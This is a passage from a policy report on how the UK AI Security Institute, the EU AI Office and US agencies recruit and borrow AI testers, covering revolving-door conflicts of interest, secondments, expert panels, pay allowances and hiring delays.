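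By then Anthropic had hired Sunak, as well as his former chief of staff and his representative at the 2023 summit. All three had worked on or close to the policy that created AISI, which tests Anthropic's models with the company's permission. Anthropic probably understands the British government's thinking on AI better than the government understands Anthropic's, though that doesn't mean any of the three has used their background against the institute.

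### The EU's industrial AI envoy

A dispute in Brussels concerns a move in the other direction, from industry into a public role. In 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, as its first special envoy for industrial AI, to advise on how to speed up the use of AI in industry. Like Clifford, Snabe is not an auditor, but he advises the institution that enforces the EU AI Act.

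Bertuzzi reports in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and its assessment of his conflicts. Some lawmakers say that Siemens tried to weaken the AI Act as it went through the legislature.

Four campaign groups went further and asked the Commission to cancel the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), argues that no safeguards could make Snabe impartial. He had suspended his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, but according to the letter he still owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million. He also sat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and the envoy's remit includes data centres. The groups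 had a good case about the shares, because suspending a board seat doesn't remove a financial interest in the company.

The Commission replied that it did not consider the Siemens chairmanship a conflict of interest. The envoy's post is unpaid and lasts only until 31 March 2027. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was fully behind the AI Act and that Snabe was "there for the other side", meaning innovation. This is partly reasonable, because an adviser on industrial uptake needs to know industry, and nobody expects them to be neutral about whether factories should use AI. It answers the complaint about shares less well, since an adviser can promote innovation without owning shares in the companies that stand to gain.

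The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September. According to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), the campaign groups had still not received a reply to their June letter, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission to send one. An inquiry is not a finding against Snabe, but in 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to address similar concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber.

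### Independent but unable to judge

The main objection to separation is that it could produce a regulator that is independent of the labs but can't judge what they tell it. Suppose a lab blames a strange test result on a harmless quirk of training. A tester who has trained large models can ask for the evidence needed to check this. One who hasn't may have to accept the explanation, and the public then gets the same lenient report as it would from a tester hoping for a job at the lab. Ignorance can also encourage cultural capture, because people who feel they lack expertise tend to defer to those who seem to know more.

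Strict separation would also make recruitment harder. A young engineer may be happy to spend two years at AISI if a lab job is still possible afterwards, but much less so if joining rules out lab jobs until the age of 35. The rule would deter some people who only want the job for their CV, but also some very good testers who don't yet know what they want to do.

Supporters of separation can answer that a public body should train its own experts and hire more from universities and security companies. That could work for biology and much of cyber security, but less well for the few jobs where lab experience matters most. Training also takes years, while labs release new models every few months. Japan tried to separate its nuclear regulator from the industry after the Fukushima accident and faced a similar shortage of expertise.

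How much the state loses through separation also depends on the job. Clifford's value to Anthropic presumably lay in his knowledge of governments and the people in them. For senior officials like him, who make policy or negotiate with labs, a long wait before joining one protects a good deal of sensitive knowledge and deprives the state of little technical skill, because they seldom run the tests. The balance is nearly the reverse for engineers who know how to get the most out of a new model. They know less about what ministers are thinking and are much harder to replace with people who have never worked at a lab.

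## The case for borrowing experts through secondments, short terms and panels

Instead of hiring a lab engineer permanently, a government can take one on loan for a year, ask a professor for a few weeks' work, or put questions to a panel. People who favour borrowing often argue that AI skills go out of date quickly. Labs release new models every few months, and the methods that got the best performance from one may not work on the next. Someone who left a lab in 2023 for a permanent government job has probably never worked inside one on agents like those AISI now tests. A steady supply of people from current research might serve the public better than permanent staff.

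Researchers also give up less if the government borrows them. Few want a civil service career, but more might accept a year of lower pay if they could return to their old job. President Kennedy told Congress in 1961 that government needed part-time experts for technical problems and that ethics laws could create needless obstacles for them. The Justice Department's opinion *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), which quotes him, lets technology workers keep their unvested shares while on loan to the government. In Britain, the Institute for Government (2022), a think tank, argued that outside specialists would pay for themselves many times over if the civil service used them properly.

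These are good reasons to borrow some staff, but a body staffed only by borrowed experts would struggle. If everyone stays for two years, half the team leaves each year. The body needs some people who stay long enough to remember what access a lab promised last time, how its previous model behaved and which tests have leaked.

### University staff, part-time advisers and guest researchers

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. Under the current rules, set out in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), an assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, allows full-time, part-time and occasional work. The agency directs the work, but a person on detail, the usual form of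 loan, stays on the home employer's payroll, so a professor can keep a university salary that the agency could not offer. The agency can reimburse the home employer for all, some or none of the cost, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal research unit.

Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to these borrowed staff too. A professor's main conflict is likely to involve research funding, because an AI lab may fund the professor's group or the university may want grants from the agency. Companies can't lend staff under the act. Salvador and colleagues see this as a serious gap because so much AI talent is in private firms. They want to expand a Pentagon program that exchanges staff with companies so that it covers AI jobs across the government.

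A special government employee is a temporary official who works for no more than 130 days in any 365, roughly half the working days in a year. The agency directs the work and may pay for it, while the person keeps an outside job. These officials must stay out of matters that affect their own finances, but they are exempt from the ban on outside pay for government work. In 1986 the Justice Department considered an exchange programme in which companies nominated employees for one-year posts of this kind and kept paying them.

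Salvador and colleagues would use this status for a "Tech Force Reserve" of people who serve part-time while continuing their private careers. They suggest that Congress give the Department of War $100 million for a pilot. A virologist or penetration tester with no ties to a lab could complete several thorough model tests in 130 days. The arrangement would work poorly for a lab employee, who might examine a rival's unreleased model one week and return to work on a competing model the next.

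NIST also takes guest researchers, who work with its staff on shared projects without becoming federal employees. Their home institutions usually pay their salaries. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered AI experts this option in December 2025, along with federal jobs and collaborations with nonprofits. A written agreement between the guest and NIST sets the length and scope of the work. This agreement matters more than an employee's contract would, because federal ethics laws mainly bind employees. If a lab pays the guest, the agreement has to specify which models and test results the guest may see.

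### The US Tech Force and its company managers

The US Tech Force is much larger, but its purpose is to modernise government technology, not to audit AI. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring early-career engineers into agencies for up to two years. The agencies direct their work and pay their salaries. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, agencies can use the "Schedule A" hiring route to avoid much of the ordinary competitive process.

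By November 2026 about 500 engineers had started work, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Salvador and colleagues. In May, though, only 10 of the roughly 200 people OPM had hired had started, a delay that a senior official at the Department of Energy blamed on slow onboarding. Even so, the scheme has already brought in about twice as many people as the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which LawAI says hired about 250 in a year.

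OPM planned to recruit more than 100 managers from private companies to supervise the engineers. It named 29 initial partners, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's public-sector business, but not Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported that the managers would take leave from their companies to become full-time government employees. They would not have to sell their shares and could return to their old jobs afterwards.

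Unvested shares raised a legal problem for experts on loan from companies, because federal employees generally may not accept outside pay for their government work. In March 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the shares could normally keep vesting if the company had granted them before the loan and treated other staff on leave the same way. It reasoned that such shares reward past work and encourage people to stay with the company. Granting new shares during the loan could break the law.

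Suppose a manager has $1.2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. Shares worth $300,000 at the original price would vest during a one-year secondment, well above the $195,200 ceiling on the ordinary federal pay scale. The company would provide most of the manager's income while the manager worked for the government.

The Justice Department based its opinion on a hypothetical employer that is not much like an AI lab. It assumed a large, listed company with many lines of business, whose employee would work on a separate technology project, have no policymaking role and stay out of anything that affected the company. It did not consider the complications of start-up shares. It also suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency might choose not to lend it staff, although the law would not require this. A lab has that kind of relationship with a government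 body that tests its models.

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that advising the government on AI while owning AI shares "would have been a no-go" in that administration. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, promised safeguards in an interview with Fortune (2026), including keeping people from the private sector out of procurement decisions. That restriction would help with software contracts, but model testers can favour a lab without buying anything from it.

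The watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) points out in its *OPM IG Complaint re Scott Kupor financial conflict of interest* (2026) that Kupor held stock in Robinhood, a Tech Force partner, and reported selling some of it in June 2026. A complaint is not a finding, but the people who run an exchange can have conflicts of interest, as can those who take part.

*Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for engineers on federal tech fellowships to move into permanent posts. The government would keep more of what they learn, and engineers with a real chance of staying would have less reason to worry about what a future employer in industry might think.

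### Secondments to the British department for AI policy

In a British secondment, the home employer usually keeps the person on its payroll, and the two organisations agree who pays. The host department directs the work, and the civil service's ethics rules apply. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has invited applications for a fellowship run as a secondment. The scheme's partners included scientific academies and techUK, a technology trade association, so it could draw on industry as well as universities.

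Other secondments to DSIT, then the department responsible for AI policy and AISI's parent, attracted criticism in March 2026, when openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* disclosed them. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology, founded by Oracle's Larry Ellison, had placed senior staff there. The AI company Faculty had lent the department a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024.

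One of the senior people was Laura Gilbert, who had led the government's own AI team. She left the civil service and soon returned on a four-month secondment to help move that team into DSIT. openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute had hired her and sent her back, but Gilbert said she was seconded from the Ellison Institute. A speaker biography from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, describes her as an Ellison employee who spent one day a week with the Tony Blair Institute and another with DSIT.

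openDemocracy called Gilbert's return a potential loophole in the rules on lobbying by former officials. The UK government had told another DSIT official who joined the Tony Blair Institute not to lobby for it or use government contacts to its advantage. Someone on secondment can influence policy from a desk inside the department, without needing to lobby anyone. On the other hand, it was sensible to want the person who had built a team to help hand it over, and the reporting does not establish that Gilbert used the post to benefit either institute.

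Tom Westgarth's secondment was closer to policymaking. The Tony Blair Institute paid for him to spend 11 months in DSIT. According to his LinkedIn page, he advised there on delivering the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The institute said the arrangement was public knowledge and that he had announced it at the time. The government said it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and that its usual ethics rules applied to everyone on secondment.

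Outsiders can't easily check whether those rules are followed. The government would not tell openDemocracy what Faculty's seconded employee had worked on. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from other departments. The contracts are not evidence that the secondment helped the company, but the public can't rule that out without knowing what the employee did.

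More information was available about an earlier loan from Faculty. During the 2024 election campaign, when Labour was in opposition, the company lent someone to Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesperson, for one day a week over two months. Labour declared this as a donation worth £36,000. Government departments do not routinely disclose such loans. The government does not publish details of defence officials' secondments to private companies either, according to openDemocracy's *Taxpayers paid to send MoD official to work for elite bank* (2026).

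Some part-time British appointments take up very little time. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists 26 days a year for Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and two days a year for each of three "AI Ambassadors". Twenty-six days is enough to oversee a report that others help to write, but even a light automated model test would take more than two.

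### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission has set a stricter rule for the outside experts who help it enforce the AI Act. On 1 June 2026 it appointed 60 people to a scientific panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise the EU AI Office and national authorities on topics such as how to evaluate models and which ones pose systemic risks. They serve renewable two-year terms and mostly keep their main jobs, so much of their income still comes from elsewhere.

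Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This would exclude a Tech Force manager on leave from OpenAI. It would also exclude professors with consultancy contracts at labs, including some who know the newest models well. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interests.

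At least 80 percent of the scientific panel's members must come from the EU or a few closely associated European countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. That leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for experts from everywhere else, including the United States and Britain.

Besides answering the Commission's questions, the panel can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning about systemic risk that can lead the Commission to evaluate a model. This gives outsiders some influence even if officials would rather leave a lab alone. But the AI Office still needs its own engineers to examine the model and interpret the results. The independence rule applies only during a member's term, so someone who hopes to join a lab afterwards may still have a reason to be lenient.

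The Commission called for applicants to the panel in June 2025 and appointed members almost a year later, two months before it began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

### A research centre outside the federal pay scale

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a more permanent way to use outside staff. The Department of Commerce would sponsor a federally funded research and development centre. A university or nonprofit would run it under contract, much as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The staff would work for the contractor, so federal pay scales and hiring rules would not apply.

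Commerce would set the centre's broad goals and give it some freedom in how to meet them. The centre's work would include model evaluation, security research and advice on export controls. Its agreement with Commerce could last up to five years before renewal. Regulation would require the centre to act in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the department.

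The federation says new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the federal ceiling, and senior researchers at least five times as much. The centre would probably struggle to match this. The federation compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is roughly $186,000 per person, which also has to cover computers and offices. A centre could pay a few people far more than the average, but it would need a much larger budget to match lab pay for most of its researchers. The federation also hopes to attract researchers who want to publish and choose their own questions, which may be more realistic than competing on pay.

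Recent centres have taken about 12 to 18 months to set up, long enough for labs to release several generations of models. The government must also have enough expertise to judge the centre's work. The federation would give this job to CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, so the plan would add to the government's in-house testers instead of replacing them. The centre's researchers could still leave for a lab, and the organisation running it might have lab contracts of its own.

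### When the tester will return to a lab

Someone on secondment from a lab knows where their next job will be and who will decide their next promotion, while an ordinary official may only be able to guess at their next job. The secondee's shares in the lab may also gain value during the secondment. A guaranteed job might make a tester feel freer to write a harsh report, but it doesn't guarantee a good bonus or interesting work. This conflict of interest is at least visible, so the public body can plan for it.

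Keeping borrowed staff away from their home employer's products could work as a safeguard for a database engineer from a large software company who spends a year at the Department of Agriculture, but it works much less well in a body that tests only a handful of AI labs. If the body tests four labs and borrows someone from one of them, that person can test only rivals' models. A harsh finding would help the home employer, and the tester would see those rivals' secrets. Where access is voluntary, a lab could reasonably refuse to share an unreleased model with a team that includes a rival's employee.

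Another safeguard would be to let lab staff build tools and teach elicitation, but leave the tests and conclusions to permanent staff. The lab staff could work on older or openly available models, without seeing anything confidential. The body would gain some of their practical skill while limiting their influence on its findings, though it would still need to keep them away from unpublished tests.

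If a regulator borrows experts only from universities, they have no job waiting at a lab, and the regulator doesn't have to protect labs' secrets from a competitor's employee. The experts may still have ties to labs, which fund academic research and recruit professors. The university could reduce this problem by disclosing that funding and keeping the expert away from work on any lab that provides it. Borrowing from universities looks like the best form of loan for biology, statistics and much of cyber security.

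For the few jobs that need recent lab experience, a public body could require people to resign from the lab instead of taking leave. Some would turn the job down because they would lose their unvested shares and their right to return. Those who accepted could still go back later, but they would have only one employer while working as testers.

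## Recruitment in Britain and the European Union

Public bodies that use loans and panels still need permanent testers, so they have to persuade skilled people to work for public-sector pay. Britain and the European Union have both been trying to do this for more than two years. By June 2026 Britain's AISI had over 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers, but it took a year and a half to find a head for its safety unit and even longer to find a lead scientific adviser.

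Part of the explanation is that AISI pays more. It also hires from more countries, offers jobs in a city where many AI researchers already live, and can skip some of the usual hiring procedure.

### How AISI gets round the civil service pay scale

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary close to what a civil servant might earn in an ordinary job, plus a technical allowance that can nearly double it. Its *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 call for researchers who could work on controlling AI agents, lists five levels. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The jobs are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists because they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

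The last column is the employer's pension contribution, at 28.97 percent of the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
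| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

A Level 5 engineer on £110,000 receives a base salary of £61,620 and an allowance of £48,380, or 44 percent of the total. The government also pays £17,851 into the engineer's pension, for a total package of £127,851. This contribution is based only on the base salary. If it applied to the full £110,000, it would be £31,867, about £14,000 more. Raising pay through an allowance therefore costs the government less than raising the base salary, but it is also worth less to the engineer.

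Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, presumably because the ordinary grades go no higher. An engineer who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 gets £10,000 more in allowance but no increase in pension contributions.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* offered a director's salary of between £100,000 and £162,500, with a pension contribution of £28,970 on a salary of £100,000. A director starting at £100,000 would get a package worth about £1,100 more than the Level 5 engineer's, and a Level 7 engineer would get considerably more than either.

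This is generous for the British civil service but not for an AI lab. At the 2025 exchange rate, £145,000 was about $196,000, almost exactly the ceiling on the ordinary American federal pay scale that year. AISI therefore needed special permission to offer its best engineers what the US government could pay without it. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which draws on Financial Times reporting, cites a salary-tracking site on which OpenAI's software engineers start at about $238,000, more than AISI's highest technical salary.

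AISI's budget doesn't look like the main reason. The AI Security Institute's *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* puts the institute's funding at £66 million a year. If 100 technical staff earned £110,000 on average, their salaries and pensions would cost about £12.8 million, or a fifth of that. Doubling their salaries through the allowance would cost another £11 million before payroll taxes. AISI could afford this, but only by spending less on computing, research grants or other staff. The harder problem may be political, since ministers would have to justify a tester's pay of £220,000 to people who earn less running hospitals and prisons.

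### Appointing specialists without open competition

Higher pay doesn't help much if a candidate has accepted another job before the government makes an offer. In 2024, AISI wanted to hire people who were used to starting work about a week after applying, and it approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what the two bodies worked out.

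Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt jobs from the usual open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, argued that the institute had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", each covering a type of job and a way of filling it. AISI could then appoint a small number of people who fitted the terms without running a full competition for each post.

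The terms require technical and behavioural interviews. AISI has to report on how it uses the approvals, and the Commission checks that it keeps to the terms. After AISI improved its processes and reporting, the Commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. The Commission has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

These safeguards are better at detecting unqualified recruits than unfair processes. A hard technical interview can show that someone is good enough for the job, but not whether a better candidate never heard about it. Many senior people in the field know each other, so managers who can appoint without advertising will tend to appoint people they know. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at senior civil service Pay Band 2 (director) and above, but most of AISI's engineers are probably too junior to appear on that list.

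The Commission also describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period. An engineer hired under an exception may therefore have to compete for a permanent job later, which would move some of the delay to the end of the contract.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has brought top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Their source is the Commission's account of class approvals, which quotes Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, saying that the process helped AISI "compete successfully" for sought-after specialists. The Commission and AISI designed the scheme together, so both have an interest in calling it a success, and the account does not include how many people AISI hired through it or how long each appointment took.

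AISI was also hiring well before the scheme existed. Petropoulos and Reddel were impressed by the lab experience of the staff it had recruited in its first three months, in 2023. Class approvals may have helped AISI keep growing, but they can't explain this early hiring.

### The AI incubator's unspent budget

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another British government unit, hired slowly even though it had money and applicants. It builds AI tools for civil servants, such as one that sorts and summarises responses to government consultations. It doesn't test frontier models, but it belonged to the same department as AISI and wanted to hire some of the same engineers.

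The incubator spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, according to Fudzilla. In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT said the underspend was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment". In February 2024 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had promised a team of 70, but by June 2025 the team had 46 people.

The unit's average salary was £67,300, almost double the civil service median of £35,680. Recent job adverts had reportedly attracted nearly 250 applications, though few of the applicants may have been good enough. DSIT denied that it had a hiring problem and said that finding the very best people "can take time".

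The incubator left £7 million unspent, of which salaries for 24 more people would have used only about £1.6 million a year at the average rate. Much of the rest was presumably for projects that those people would have run. For a body that tests AI models, the equivalent would be paying for computing time that nobody is available to use.

### Headcount and departures at AISI

Published figures for AISI's total staff vary. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that AISI had around 250 staff that August, about 90 of them technical. When AISI advertised for a director in June 2026, it gave a total of about 200, over 100 of them technical.

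If both counts are accurate and cover the same kinds of worker, the number of non-technical staff fell from about 160 to 100 or fewer in ten months. Alternatively, only one count may have included contractors or people on loan. The technical figures are easier to reconcile and suggest that AISI's testing and research staff grew slightly.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still seems worried about keeping staff. In mid-2026 it advertised for someone to work on pay, reward and retention. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, described these as "top priorities" for the director and the chief technology officer. The person would gather data on what other employers pay, prepare cases for senior staff's pay and help develop unusual forms of reward. They would work with a project lead who already worked on pay. AISI offered £44,620 with no technical allowance, about £20,000 less than its most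 junior engineers earn.

The advert suggests that AISI's leaders didn't think the existing allowance had solved the retention problem, though it doesn't show that many staff were leaving.

In June 2026 AISI's website named four executives: Adam Beaumont, the interim director; Leung; Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist; and Chris Summerfield, a research director. By the end of September, three of the four had given up their full-time posts. Beaumont returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, stepped back because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Irving left for family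 reasons, and in *Reflections on AISI* he offered to stay on as an adviser and help recruit research directors. AISI also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director.

None of the three gave pay as a reason or announced a move to a lab, so their departures are poor evidence that higher salaries would have kept them. The departures do show that a few people held much of AISI's lab experience. The new director, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who helped set up AISI. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, has spent a decade in government departments. Both seem reasonable choices for jobs that involve ministers and security agencies, but neither can substitute for someone who has led research inside a lab.

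AISI asked its new director to stay for at least three years, though the contract does not require it. The director now shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who is responsible for the science. This could make the top posts easier to fill, because AISI no longer needs one person who can manage both a research programme and relations with the intelligence services.

In October the AI Security Institute (AISI) had eight listings on its job board. At least four were expressions of interest, which collect names for possible future jobs, including one for research directors. By November its careers page showed almost no open technical roles. AISI may have filled the posts it had money for. It probably finds research directors harder to recruit than engineers, since it keeps a standing invitation open for them.

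In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap DSIT and move AI policy, along with engagement with AISI, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026)). DSIT had made the case for class approvals and held the allowance of exceptions, so the Cabinet Office will now have to take over both. Being closer to the prime minister may help with this, but it also makes AISI's freedom to hire depend more directly on whether the prime minister of the day values AISI.

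### Contracts and hiring at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has grown steadily, though more slowly than planned. It had about 100 staff in May 2025, when Kroet reported a plan for 140 full-time posts by the end of the year (*EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). By autumn it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35, which would have brought the total to about 160. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. She said most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

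The safety unit is the fairest comparison with AISI's technical staff, because the rest of the office includes people who write rules or promote the use of AI. AISI's technical staff outnumber the safety unit by more than two to one. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. The EU's cyber security agency and the Commission's scientific panel can help with some of the work, but neither supplies full-time testers.

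Pay is part of the difficulty. In 2025, Transformer looked at jobs at the office that paid $55,000 to $120,000, compared with roughly $88,000 to $196,000 for AISI's technical levels. The gap in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, thought the salaries would be good in almost any other field. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, said the rigid pay scales left managers little room to offer more to someone from a private company.

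The European Commission's next recruitment drive keeps the ordinary contract terms. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications in July 2026 for about 40 contract jobs during 2027, to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The jobs are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so not all of the recruits will be able to test a model. The recruitment depends on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission may postpone or cancel it.

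A Spanish engineer at a San Francisco lab who saw the call would meet the citizenship rule, but would also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Spanish and English would qualify, so the language rule probably excludes few Europeans in this field. The engineer would have to register in the EU's recruitment database and send a separate form by 8 September. The office keeps these forms and searches them whenever a post becomes free. It may then invite the best matches to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing does not guarantee a job.

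If hired, the engineer would move to Brussels on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years in total. Resigning from a lab for a one-year contract is much riskier than resigning for a permanent post, especially for someone who forfeits unvested shares. A short contract may suit someone who wants to try government and then leave, but it also makes the recruit more likely to look for another job in the industry soon.

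These recruits will also arrive late, at least five months after the Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

Hiring at the office often takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Uuk told Transformer that the office needed more staff to meet its legal deadlines.

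Even so, the office has attracted some people with strong technical backgrounds. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford University and the think tank RAND, was the safety unit's first member. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI, which pays more than the AI Office. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. These numbers are far too small to show which is the more attractive employer.

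### The two empty posts

When the AI Office opened in mid-2024, the Commission had filled all of its senior jobs except head of the AI safety unit and chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). News about both was expected that summer or later. These were the two senior jobs most closely tied to testing models. The other unit heads included Commission officials who already worked on AI policy, and such people were probably much easier to find in Brussels.

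The Commission has now filled both. In December 2025, about 18 months after the office opened, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit would go to Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. Someone with this background may be good at getting a decision through the Commission, but will depend on others to judge whether a test was hard enough.

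The adviser's post took longer to fill. The Commission looked inside the EU institutions first and found nobody suitable, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. It then advertised the job publicly in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, but a year later the post was still empty. As the EU was starting to enforce key parts of the act, the University of Oxford announced in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* that one of its professors had the job. The appointment was public by August 2026 and came between 12 and 20 months after applications closed.

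Abate works on verification and control, which uses mathematics to establish whether a system that behaves partly at random will stay within set limits. He is the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel asked for in 2024. His field is further from the practical work of drawing out a language model's full capabilities, so the office will still need people who have done that work.

Nationality seems to have narrowed the search for an adviser. The Commission said it would prefer someone from a European country. EU institutions can employ nationals of other countries under certain conditions, and in 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as a chief economist with a say in cases against big technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Officials would then have had good reason to avoid a non-European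 candidate, however well qualified.

### Pay, speed, nationality and place

Pay explains why neither AISI nor the EU AI Office can hire freely from the labs, but it explains much less about why AISI recruited more successfully. The two bodies' salaries are closer to each other than to a lab's, particularly after tax. An engineer willing to give up several hundred thousand dollars a year to work in government may not choose between London and Brussels over a difference of $50,000.

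The Commission's long search for an adviser is good evidence that procedure mattered. Dozens of people applied at the salary on offer, yet the Commission took at least a year to choose one. It lost the first few months by looking only at its own staff, which had nothing to do with the salary. Pay may also have slowed the search by putting off the strongest candidates. The British incubator also had applicants and money but not enough new staff.

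AISI can choose from more nationalities, which is probably its largest advantage unrelated to pay. The EU office must normally hire citizens of the 27 member countries, and Transformer reported informal pressure to balance nationalities among staff, which could count against a good applicant from a well-represented country. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI workers at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many of the most sought-after people moved to the United States for higher pay. The limits on pay and nationality compound each other, because the people the Commission can hire are often already earning American salaries.

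Many of those who stay in Europe prefer cities with an AI industry. Pal's list of such cities included London, Paris and Amsterdam, but not Brussels. Someone who joins AISI from Google DeepMind can keep the same home and friends, and has other AI employers nearby if the job goes badly. Having labs nearby also makes it easier to go back to one. London's location can be a disadvantage, as it was when Irving wanted to move back to California.

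Both bodies can offer a sense of mission, but the jobs differ. AISI offers researchers early access to models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compared its design to that of "great startups within government". It also had support from the top of government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI's origin to a 2023 meeting between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The EU office's new technology specialists will also build and run tests, but they will spend some of their time working with lawyers to investigate possible breaches of the law. Some engineers would find it more worthwhile to test a model when the results can lead to a fine, but most researchers have trained for work more like AISI's.

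AISI also started with more money, £100 million against €46.5 million for the EU office. The two cases differ in too many ways to separate the effect of each advantage. On this evidence, though, nationality rules and slow hiring probably held the EU office back more than its salaries did, at least in recruiting mid-career engineers. Pay is likely to matter more for the few senior researchers who could lead a testing programme, and AISI's worries about retention suggest that even its higher salaries may not be enough.

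The rules on nationality and speed would also be easier to change. Britain's class approvals needed no new law, because the power to make exceptions already existed. The Commission can also hire people from outside the EU, and could do so for a handful of technical posts without raising anyone's salary. It would have to be willing to defend the first appointment against the kind of criticism Scott Morton faced.

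## Recruitment in the United States

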